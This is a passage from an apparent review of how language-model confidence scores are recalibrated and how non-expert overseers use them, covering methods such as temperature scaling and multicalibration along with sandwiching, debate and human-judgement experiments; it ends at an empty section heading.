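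Probes are also better at identifying which questions a model can answer than which of its answers are right. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that Qwen3-14B gave to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was hardly more accurate than choosing the most common answer.

Errors that the model made consistently remained a problem here too. In a further experiment, Xi and colleagues trained on questions from MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and asked the model each test question four times, with the options in a different order each time. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89, depending on the method, and 0.67 for the probe. Asking again and comparing answers would not have exposed these errors.

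## Recalibrating confidence for one domain

A developer can correct a model's confidence scores without retraining it. Recalibration replaces each score with the accuracy that experts have measured among answers with similar scores, so 90% might become 65%. The answers don't change. The calculation takes seconds and also works on the confidence a model states, even if its internals are secret, but getting graded answers from the relevant field is expensive.

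### Why a pooled score misleads

A model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated in one field, and a correction fitted to answers from all fields together won't fix that. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 675 of 750 general questions right (90%) but only 125 of 250 legal ones (50%). It is right 80% of the time overall, so the correction would change nothing, even though the model is overconfident by 30 points in law and underconfident by 10 points elsewhere.

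Separate corrections would change the legal scores to 50% and the others to 90%. This would also raise AUROC over the whole set from 0.50 to 0.73, because legal answers would rank below the rest. Among the legal answers, AUROC would stay at 0.50, since they would all have the same score.

Real models show milder versions of this. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) measured the calibration of LLaMA-65B on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The expected calibration error (ECE) was lower for all subjects combined than for most subjects individually. One combination of five subjects had an ECE of 0.02, while the ECE for virology alone was 250% higher.

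Small samples exaggerate such differences. A perfectly calibrated model whose 100 answers were spread evenly over ten confidence bands would have a measured ECE of about 0.10 by chance. Li and colleagues report the same pattern on a test with larger samples, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling adjusts the probabilities of a model's options with a single number, *T*. If *z<sub>k</sub>* is the model's raw score for option *k* out of *K*, the new confidence is

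$$q = \max_{k}\ \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

A *T* above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and a *T* below 1 concentrates it. With two options and *T* = 2, for example, a probability of 95% becomes 81%. Changing *T* doesn't change which option is most probable. Developers choose the *T* that gives the right answers in a graded sample the highest overall probability.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found temperature scaling surprisingly effective in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. On an image-recognition task with 100 categories, it cut one network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method with about 10,000 adjustable numbers raised the ECE to 25.5%, because it fitted the quirks of the 5,000 images used to tune it. On document classification, no method was consistently best.

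Temperature scaling has a floor. If the only possibilities are "right" and "wrong", it can move a score of 90% towards 50% but never below. It therefore can't correct a chatbot that states 90% confidence and is right 30% of the time. Platt scaling can, because it adds an offset *b*:

$$q = \sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p) + b\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *σ*, the inverse of the logit, turns the result back into a probability. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −3.04, a stated 99% becomes 83%, 90% becomes 30% and 70% becomes 10%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the confidence conveyed by a model's wording and found that Platt scaling consistently beat temperature scaling and isotonic regression.

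Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean lower accuracy. With *y<sub>i</sub>* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it finds the function *f* that solves

$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(p_i)-y_i\bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to } f(p)\le f(p') \text{ whenever } p\le p'$$

Suppose experts grade 100 answers at each of four confidence scores, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and find accuracies of 40%, 55%, 50% and 70%. The drop from 55% to 50% breaks the rule that accuracy must not fall as the score rises, so the method merges those two groups. The new scores are 40%, 52.5%, 52.5% and 70%.

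### Recalibrating from ungraded questions

Li and colleagues tried to correct a model's confidence on a subject without grading new answers from that subject. They trained a separate model, the recalibrator, on 20,000 artificial mixtures of subjects, such as 80% biology and 20% history, for which they had the right answers. The recalibrator takes 20 ungraded questions and predicts how accurate the main model will be above each confidence level. Training penalised overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates.

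The table shows the average ECE on new mixtures of MMLU subjects.

| Correction | PaLM2-Large | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| One temperature for all subjects | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| Temperature fitted to 20 graded answers from the mixture | 0.079 | 0.120 |
| Few-shot recalibration from 20 ungraded questions | 0.053 | 0.074 |
| The mixture's true accuracy curve | 0.009 | 0.016 |

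Twenty graded answers are too few to estimate accuracy, so using them made the confidence estimates worse overall. The recalibrator did better, but for PaLM2-Large it removed less than a fifth as much error as perfect knowledge of the mixture would have.

The recalibrator was more useful for choosing a cut-off. When Li and colleagues wanted at least 90% of PaLM2-Large's accepted answers to be right, the recalibrator's cut-off achieved this on 85% of the mixtures, compared with 64% for a cut-off based on all subjects together. However, it also rejected more right answers.

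The recalibrator was trained on graded questions from every MMLU subject, so these results don't show that it works in a field with no graded questions. Li and colleagues did test it on unseen domains of XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It reached the 90% target on 74% of mixtures, compared with 63% for the pooled cut-off. But the unseen domains differed in language and genre, and judging the answers takes no specialist training.

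### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{score} = v,\ \text{answer in group } g) = v \quad \text{for every } v \text{ and } g$$

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2017) introduced the idea to protect groups of people from discrimination. For language models, the groups can be subjects. A question about medical negligence belongs to both medicine and law, so correcting the legal scores can make the medical ones less accurate. The usual algorithm therefore works in rounds. Each round finds the combination of group and score with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of the answers, and shifts that score to the measured accuracy. The algorithm stops when the remaining gaps are small. In the example with 1,000 questions,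 it would correct law first, since 0.25 × 0.30² is larger than 0.75 × 0.10².

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) tested this on MMLU with four small open models. The paper reports squared errors, and the table gives their square roots, which show the typical gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Correction | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
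| None | 36 points | 25 points |
| Measured accuracy of each band, all subjects pooled | 22 points | 23 points |
| Two-parameter scaling, all subjects pooled | 10 points | 8 points |
| Multicalibration | 9 points | 8 points |

Multicalibration removed most of the error, but so did a pooled correction with the same formula as Platt scaling. The models' confidence was probably off in a similar way in most subjects, unlike in the invented example, where the errors in law and the other fields go in opposite directions. A developer should therefore try the pooled correction first and check it separately in each field.

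Confidence scores corrected by subject can still be too high for some answers within a subject and too low for others. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examined Qwen3-8B's answers to computer-security questions after correcting its scores by topic. Answers with scores between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, and 90.6% for the rest.

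Fedorova and colleagues therefore had a second model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected an earlier claim, and used the answers to form additional groups. On MMLU-Pro, the Brier score fell from 0.163 with topics alone to 0.139 with both kinds of group. The typical gap in the worst topic was still about 24 points, compared with 36 after a pooled correction. Some topics are small enough for chance to inflate these figures.

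Most of this work uses questions with short answers. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) applies multicalibration to the factual accuracy of longer texts, which are closer to what a patient or litigant receives from a chatbot.

### Borrowing a correction from another field

An overseer in a field without graded answers might use a correction from a field that has them. Fedorova and colleagues tried this with four question sets. The table shows Qwen3-8B's Brier score (lower is better) on MMLU. Without correction, it was 0.233.

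| Correction fitted on | Qwen3-8B's accuracy there | Pooled | By topic | By features of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83% | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.118 |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.128 |
| PopQA | 21% | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 |

On MMLU, the correction fitted on MMLU-Pro worked almost as well as the one fitted on MMLU itself. The correction fitted on PopQA, a set of short factual questions that the model mostly gets wrong, nearly doubled the error because it lowered the scores of answers that were mostly right. A correction fitted on easy questions makes the opposite mistake and leaves too much confidence on hard ones, which is more dangerous for an overseer.

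Corrections based on the written reasoning held up better, perhaps because hesitation is a bad sign in any subject. But they require access to that reasoning and a second model to classify it.

In *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), temperatures fitted on one of four factual question sets gave an expected calibration error (ECE) 0.089 higher on the other sets than on the set used for fitting. Using a temperature from another set was still far better than using none. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B imply an average ECE of roughly 0.15 with such a temperature, compared with 0.38 without any correction.

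Yeh and colleagues found that Platt scaling fitted on any of three question sets improved calibration on the other two, reducing error by an average of 12% to 62%. They point out that a correction can transfer when the model errs in the same direction on both sets. The models were overconfident on all of Tan and colleagues' sets too, which would explain why corrections fitted on other sets helped there. However, an overseer can't know whether a model is overconfident or underconfident in a new field without graded answers from that field.

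Tan and colleagues also propose a method that needs no graded answers. It takes the probabilities for a chatbot's answer from the base model, which is the version before chat training and tends to be better calibrated. For Llama-3.1-8B, this cut ECE on TriviaQA from 0.173 to 0.031, nearly as low as temperature scaling did. On the harder Natural Questions, ECE was still 0.246, compared with 0.046 for temperature scaling. Customers of closed services usually can't use the method, because it requires access to the base model.

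### Conformal prediction and reweighting

Conformal prediction also relies on graded questions. Testoni and Calixto used it to build sets of options meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. Suppose experts have marked the right option for 99 questions. For each question, the developer computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, then sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest. If that is 0.93, the set for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.07. The overseer can take a large set as a sign that the model is unsure.

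The guarantee holds on average over questions like those in the graded sample. If three quarters of the questions are general and a quarter legal, the sets could contain the right answer 95% of the time on general questions and only 75% on legal ones, and still reach 90% overall. The method also has practical drawbacks. All four conformal methods for language models in the survey by Liu and colleagues require several generations per question, and only one works without access to the model's internals.

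Reweighting adapts the guarantee to a different mix of questions. Each graded question *x* counts in proportion to how much more common such questions are in the new setting:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{graded}}(x)}$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 graded questions are legal, but half of a firm's questions are. Each legal question then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the others a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The cut-off now depends heavily on 100 questions, and the 1,000 graded answers are worth only about as much as 360 equally weighted ones:

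$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{2{,}778} \approx 360$$

Reweighting cannot help with legal questions if the graded sample contains none. The weights must also reflect differences that matter, which She and colleagues' weights failed to do on MedXpertQA. Reweighting also assumes that only the mix of questions has changed. If a new statute changes the right answers, the old grades are wrong and reweighting cannot correct them.

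### Why recalibration can't improve the ranking

A correction that always turns a higher score into a higher score can't change AUROC. The proof takes three steps:

1. AUROC depends only on which answer scores higher in each pair of a right and a wrong answer, or whether the two tie.
2. Let *f* be a strictly increasing correction. If *s* is greater than *t*, then *f*(*s*) is greater than *f*(*t*), and if *s* equals *t*, then *f*(*s*) equals *f*(*t*).
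3. Every pair therefore counts the same before and after the correction, so AUROC stays the same.

Suppose a model is right 15% of the time and its scores, all between 60% and 100%, have nothing to do with which answers are right. Recalibration will turn each score into 15%. That is a valuable warning to a patient who was about to act on an answer marked 95%. But an expert who can check only 200 of 1,000 answers still can't use the scores to choose which ones, so they will find about 170 errors and miss about 680.

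Fedorova and colleagues' results come close to this case. The pooled correction cut Qwen3-8B's Brier score on MMLU-Pro from 0.359 to 0.184. But the model was right 75.4% of the time, and stating 75.4% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.186. The original confidence scores contained almost no usable information about which answers were right.

The proof covers Platt scaling with a positive *a*, but not every method described here. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may raise or lower AUROC slightly. Temperature scaling can reorder questions with more than two options. If a model gives one answer 60% and splits the rest evenly among three alternatives, *T* = 2 lowers its confidence to 41%. If it gives another answer 55% and nearly all the rest to one rival, *T* = 2 lowers its confidence only to about 52%, so the second answer now ranks higher. These changes are side effects,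 because neither method uses new information about the answers.

Corrections by group use new information. In the computer-security example, grouping 87 similarly scored answers by their reasoning separates 34 that are right half the time from 53 that are right nine times out of ten. Ranking the answers by group alone gives an AUROC of about 0.76. But knowing only that a question is about law doesn't help a lawyer choose between two answers to it.

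### How many answers experts have to grade

If experts grade *n* answers and find a share *p* of them right, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 graded answers and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 points. That is enough to show that answers given with 95% confidence are right only about 80% of the time, but not to distinguish 80% from 75%. Those 100 answers cover only one confidence band, so the same precision in ten bands requires 1,000 gradings, and halving the margin requires 4,000. If each grading takes ten minutes, an expert needs about four working weeks to do 1,000.

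Temperature and Platt scaling need fewer graded answers, because every answer helps to estimate the same one or two numbers. They are less reliable if the true relation between confidence and accuracy doesn't fit their formulas.

Multicalibration needs more graded answers. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), the number required for an error of *ε* grows roughly as 1/*ε*³, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. Greater precision requires both narrower bands and more answers in each.

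### When the graders can't judge the answers

Non-experts are cheaper, but their mistakes become part of the correction. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the graders accept 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The accuracy they measure is

$$0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.74$$

Recalibration will then set the average confidence to 74%, which is 14 points too high. If the same graders check the result, they will find it perfectly calibrated. More grading by the same graders would only measure the wrong figure more precisely.

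Recalibration is biased when graders misjudge answers, and the bias can be worse if the model's tone sways them. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 60% whether it sounds certain or hesitant. Graders accept 90% of correct answers in both cases, but they accept 70% of wrong answers when the model sounds certain and 30% when it hesitates. They will measure accuracy as 82% for confident answers and 66% for hesitant ones, and recalibrating on their grades will preserve a difference that doesn't exist.

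If the graders' error rates are known, a developer can undo the bias:

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{0.74 - 0.50}{0.90 - 0.50} = 0.60$$

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) extends this idea to multicalibration. In its tests on artificial data, where the pattern of labelling errors was known, the estimation error shrank in proportion to the square root of the number of labels, as it would with correct labels. But the error is larger for the same number of labels. In the example, dividing by 0.40 makes the margin of error two and a half times as large, so 100 gradings leave a margin of more than 20 points.

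Measuring the error rates also requires a sample that both experts and non-experts have graded. If the non-experts accept 40% of wrong answers but the developer assumes 50%, the developer will estimate accuracy at 60% when it is actually 68%.

Fedorova and colleagues suggest that a more capable language model could grade answers that lack labels, though they advise caution. If the grading model makes the same mistakes as the model it grades, it will mark those wrong answers correct, as the non-experts do.

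### When it is worth the cost, and for how long

Recalibration makes most sense for an organisation that sends many similar questions to the same model. A hospital with 20,000 such questions a year could have experts grade 1,000 of the answers, then use the grades to decide what level of confidence is high enough to skip a specialist's review. For a patient with one question, asking the specialist is cheaper than having a sample graded.

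It would be sensible to grade about 100 answers first. This gives the model's accuracy to within 8 to 10 points and a rough AUROC, to within about 0.12 if 80 of the answers are right. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, there is little point in grading 900 more to correct each confidence band separately, because recalibration could only give the organisation the model's overall accuracy, which it already has.

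A developer could also pay for the grading once and show corrected scores to everyone, including people who could never grade an answer themselves. The system would have to recognise which field a question belongs to. Dela Torre asked ChatGPT whether her attorney was gaslighting her, and software that classified her question by its wording might have applied the correction for relationship advice.

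A new version of the model can make the correction obsolete. Tan and colleagues measured the open model OLMo 2 after each of three stages of the training that turned it into a chatbot. Its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.163 after the first stage, 0.196 after the second and 0.212 after the third, so a correction made after the first stage would probably have been too weak for the finished model. Customers of an online service may not know that the model has changed.

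Changes in law or medical practice can do the same even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a model answers 80% of a firm's legal questions correctly, and then a new statute reverses the correct answers to a fifth of them. India's amendments reversed the answers in some contract disputes in this way. If the model keeps applying the old rule and its old errors stay wrong, its accuracy drops to about 64%, but its corrected confidence remains at 80%.

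Regular grading can reveal such a change, though not always quickly. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, a new sample of 100 answers will show a statistically significant drop only about two times in three. The graders also have to know about the new rule, or they will mark outdated answers as correct.

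## What non-expert overseers do with a model's confidence

Recalibration can turn an inflated 90% into an accurate 65%, but the new number helps only if the people who read it make better decisions. Many overseers never see a number and instead read an answer and an explanation, then decide how far to trust them. Researchers have studied both situations, mostly with people who could not reliably answer the questions on their own.

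### People with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of the sandwiching design in 2022. They hired ten people through a data-labelling company and gave them a chatbot that often made mistakes. Five people answered 100 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with the chatbot's help and another 100 without it. The other five did the same with QuALITY, which asks about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, so they had to get the relevant facts from the chatbot.

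Published answer keys replaced the experts. Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a five-step scale from 25%, a pure guess, to 100%. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the five steps, in percentage points.

| | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: confidence | MMLU: calibration error | QuALITY: accuracy | QuALITY: confidence | QuALITY: calibration error |
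|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 54% | 6 | 48.6% | 38% | 17 |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | – | 16 | 66.9% | – | 17 |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 80% | 12 | 76.8% | 75% | 7 |

People using the chatbot were more accurate than either alone, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy did. On QuALITY they had been underconfident, so the rise brought their confidence in line with their accuracy. On MMLU they went from slightly underconfident to about five points overconfident, and their calibration error doubled. QuALITY participants could check an answer by asking for a quotation and searching the story for it, while MMLU participants could only cross-examine the chatbot, for instance by presenting each option as a separate true-or-false question and resetting the conversation between questions. Bowman and colleagues saw some MMLU participants accept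 false claims that sounded confident and plausible.

Bowman and colleagues also combined the participants' answers, giving more weight to confident ones. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, and 81% of those answers were right. An organisation that reviewed only the answers below 99% confidence would have missed about 16 of the 22 errors.

The results come from only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who did far better working alone than the rest. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which real overseers seldom do, and this showed them which strategies worked.

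*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the data and suggests a less encouraging explanation, that participants often answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them. On MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot, though this may be because longer conversations went with harder questions.

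A rough calculation shows that this would be enough. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, for a score of 55%. If the person instead accepts the chatbot's answers to the rest, and 57% of those are right, the score rises to 74%. Both figures are close to the actual results. The strategy requires no skill at detecting a wrong answer, but it stops working once the model can correctly answer nearly every question the person can.

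### Judges who mostly defer

For their experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which laypeople were unlikely to know more than the model. In the first experiment, 192 people answered two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the chatbot, a version of GPT-3.5, was usually but not always right. It answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

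Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the chatbot and 71% afterwards. Accepting all of its answers would have given them 75%. The conversations did provide some warning of wrong answers, since the odds that participants gave the chatbot's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right but only about 2.2 when it was wrong.

Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. This is a one-round version of debate, an oversight method in which two copies of a model defend opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood, so that a judge who could not answer the question can still recognise the better case. Participants who read both arguments scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that chance could explain. They did clearly better than the others on the questions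 the chatbot had got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

Participants who read both arguments were not better calibrated. Their average Brier score was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others (lower is better). The others had put more trust in a chatbot that was right three times out of four, so their confidence usually improved their scores. The same trust in a chatbot that was wrong half the time would have produced poor scores.

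Earlier debate experiments had looked more promising, partly because they used a weaker comparison. According to Recchia and colleagues, Julian Michael's team in 2023 and Khan's in 2024 compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges did better with debate. Khan's team also found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made them less accurate.

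A deployed model argues for its own answer, which is usually right. Kenton and colleagues tested this arrangement in 2024 with weaker language models as judges, and found that debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy. Debate helped the judges when the model's own answer was wrong but hurt them when it was right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than just hearing a leading model's answer and reasons.

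### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, from similar fields, along with GPT-4's answers and reasoning. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. After this research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even on questions where it was wrong. Paying later participants a $15 bonus for each right answer did not prevent this.

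Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually comes with several true statements, and a participant who confirms one of them may then trust the conclusion too.

The experiment doesn't fully establish the cause. GPT-4 may have failed on questions where online sources are misleading, in which case research would increase people's confidence in its answers even without any bias. Only ten people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, which limits the comparison. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the 106 people who saw the answer, though two of the ten scored higher than all 106.

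Half of the 106 also received a GPT-4-written list of points to investigate, but it didn't help them. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to guide a non-expert's research productively.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Neither experiment compared the judges' confidence with the model's own, but *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) did. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. They did not see the model's token probabilities, which the study used to measure the model's confidence.

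| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the MMLU questions.

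Readers seldom knew enough to make up for this. In the MMLU experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the model sounded and how much it wrote. Readers sensibly trusted answers less when the model used phrases such as "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for statements of confidence alone, a difference too small to mean much.

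This suggests matching the model's wording to its probability as a simple remedy. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by keeping only the ratings where the two already matched, and readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. They calculated this from existing ratings rather than running a new trial, and the remedy depends on the probabilities being informative. On MedXpertQA, where the confidence of five recent models had an average AUROC of 0.52, matched wording would give readers almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

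In the audit *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) looked for warning signs in the text of answers from the small on-device model that Apple offers app developers. They collected 3,019 short answers to which the model gave at least 80% confidence, of which 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. They trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart from 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. The simpler classifier had an AUROC of 0.548 and the more complex one 0.566.

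Pandey and colleagues call this equivalent to chance, meaning reliably below 0.60, which they consider barely useful. They also write that Apple's errors are harder to detect than those of three comparable models, but by their own figures Gemma's are slightly harder, at 0.542. The classifiers could not judge whether an answer made sense, so a knowledgeable reader might do much better. The result is discouraging for someone who can judge only how an answer reads, but it comes from one small model and mostly general questions. Larger models' errors may be easier to detect.

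### Showing people a number

When a model's text reveals little about its confidence, an interface could display the confidence score. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) asked 20 people to judge 100 answers from an older question-answering system that was right 35% of the time. Each group of five saw a different score or none.

| Score shown | ECE of the score | Share of accepted answers that were right |
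|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37% |
| Original confidence | 0.304 | 38% |
| After temperature scaling | 0.047 | 44% |
| Consistency during training, shown as 0 or 1 | 0.331 | 50% |

Without a confidence score, participants were hardly better at choosing which answers to accept than if they had accepted them at random. The best-calibrated score helped, but a score with a much worse expected calibration error (ECE) helped more. That second score was 1 if the system had given the same answer at several stages of its training, and 0 if not. Participants who overruled it made their decisions worse. If they had always followed it, they would have done better still, and 53% of the answers they accepted would have been right. With five people per group, the exact differences are uncertain.

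A larger experiment compared a confidence score with other kinds of information. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. Four of the five groups also saw predictions from a statistical model that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. One of these groups learned the model's overall accuracy (80%), another saw the model's confidence in each prediction, and a third saw how accurate the model had been for similar people.

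Four of the model's eight errors came with a high score and four with a low one. The table's last two columns show participants' odds of accepting these errors, relative to people who saw only the prediction.

| Information shown | Right decisions | Odds of following a high-score error | Odds of following a low-score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
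| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Showing people the model's overall accuracy made no significant difference. Showing its accuracy for similar people helped, but so did showing ordinary confidence, and the difference between those two groups is too small to mean anything. Both kinds of score made people more likely to reject errors with low scores and accept errors with high ones. These effects roughly cancelled out, so across all eight errors, the two groups followed the model about as often as people who saw only its prediction. They did better because they followed it more often when it was right.

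*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies this experiment to doctors and describes information about the AI's performance on similar past cases as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The 2025 results don't support that. People who saw this information were more likely to follow confident errors than people who saw only the prediction, though perhaps less likely than those who saw the confidence score.

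The findings also may not apply to medicine, because the participants were laypeople who could judge incomes nearly as well as the model could. And someone has to know how the similar cases turned out. A survey supplied the true incomes, but experts would have to grade past diagnoses or legal advice, as they do for recalibration by group.

### Would an expert use the same score differently?

None of these experiments showed the same confidence score to experts and non-experts, so they can't measure how much expertise matters. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who reported medical or legal experience did not do significantly better than the others. But those participants saw no score, and the analysis averaged over all the fields, which could have hidden, for example, a nurse's advantage on the surgery questions.

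There is a good reason to expect a difference. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in a diagnosis, but answers like it are right only 60% of the time. A specialist notices a detail that is ten times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. A patient notices only that the explanation is a little vague, which is 1.5 times as common in wrong answers. Each of them combines the score with what they noticed:

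$$\text{odds that the answer is right} = \frac{\text{odds implied by the score}}{\text{how much more common the clue is in wrong answers}}$$

| Reader | Belief with the stated 90% | Belief with an accurate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 47% | 13% |
| Patient | 86% | 50% |

An inflated confidence score misleads both the specialist and the patient, but the specialist still has reason to recheck the answer. The patient would probably accept it, even if it is no more likely to be right than wrong.

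### Sending doubtful questions to people

A system can also use confidence scores to decide which questions to send to a person. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 laypeople. The questions came from sources such as GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and tests of spotting deception. Their system used GPT-5-mini's answer unless the model's recalibrated confidence was low, in which case it could use the most common answer among several people.

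GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, people alone on 49.9%, and the best combination of the two on 69.3%. That 0.4-point gain over the model alone is too small to detect in a study of this size. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a system that always chose the correct answer when only one of them was right could have gained 8.9 points over the model alone.

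Xu and colleagues blame this partly on the confidence scores, which didn't identify the errors that people could fix. The scores did identify doubtful answers, since GPT-5-mini was right on only 37.7% of a subset of questions where it was least confident. But people were right on only 28.4% of those questions, so handing them all over to people would have lowered accuracy. On two of the three deception tests, people and the model tended to catch different things. People were slightly more accurate than the model on one of these two tests (83.3% against 81.7%) and much less accurate on the other (42.2% against 57.8%). But the confidence scores had an AUROC of about 0.50 on the deception tests, which is no better than chance, so they couldn't be used to choose which questions to hand over.

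Showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy on the low-confidence questions to 38.3%. Most of the improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose 17.4 points. The 5.3-point gain on questions it had answered incorrectly could be chance. As in the income experiment, the extra information mainly helped people accept correct answers.

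Xu and colleagues note that experts might get very different results, especially on graduate-level science. A specialist who receives the model's low-confidence answers can correct many of them, but nobody reviews its confident errors.

### How confident errors can become permanent

A system that sends experts only its low-confidence answers could make its confident errors harder to find over time. The step-by-step argument below uses invented numbers, not experimental results.

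1. A model answers 1,000 specialist questions. It is confident about 700, of which 560 are right, and doubtful about 300, of which 120 are right.
2. Experts review the 300 doubtful answers and correct all 180 errors. Nobody reviews the other 700.
3. The organisation stores all 1,000 answers as correct. Its records now contain 140 errors, all of them from confident answers.
4. The developer trains the next version on these records. It learns from the experts' corrections, but the training also reinforces the 140 errors.
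5. The developer recalibrates the new version on the same records. If unreviewed answers count as right, answers that repeat the old errors look correct, and high confidence seems more accurate than it is. If only the experts' grades count, the developer has no data on confident answers.
6. The new version is confident about more questions, so experts see fewer of them. They also find fewer errors, which looks like progress.

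After the first round, the organisation knows of 180 errors and would put the model's accuracy at 82%. The true figure is 68%.

The loop assumes that nothing else exposes a confident error. In court, an opposing lawyer or a judge may find a false citation. Doctors may re-examine a diagnosis if the patient gets worse. Errors last longest where the consequences appear late or have several possible causes. The fourth step could also go better than described if the corrections teach the model something that fixes its confident errors too. Experts could break the loop by grading a random sample of confident answers. In the example, they would find about 20 errors in a sample of 100.

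If laypeople grade the answers, confident errors may survive even when someone reviews them. Readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment trusted longer explanations more, whether or not the answers were right, so a model trained on such judgements could learn to write at length instead of answering correctly. Bowman and colleagues mention that their company's models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before training on human feedback and less so afterwards. That fits the argument, but it doesn't show that the raters' lack of expertise caused the drop.

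### When better than random is enough

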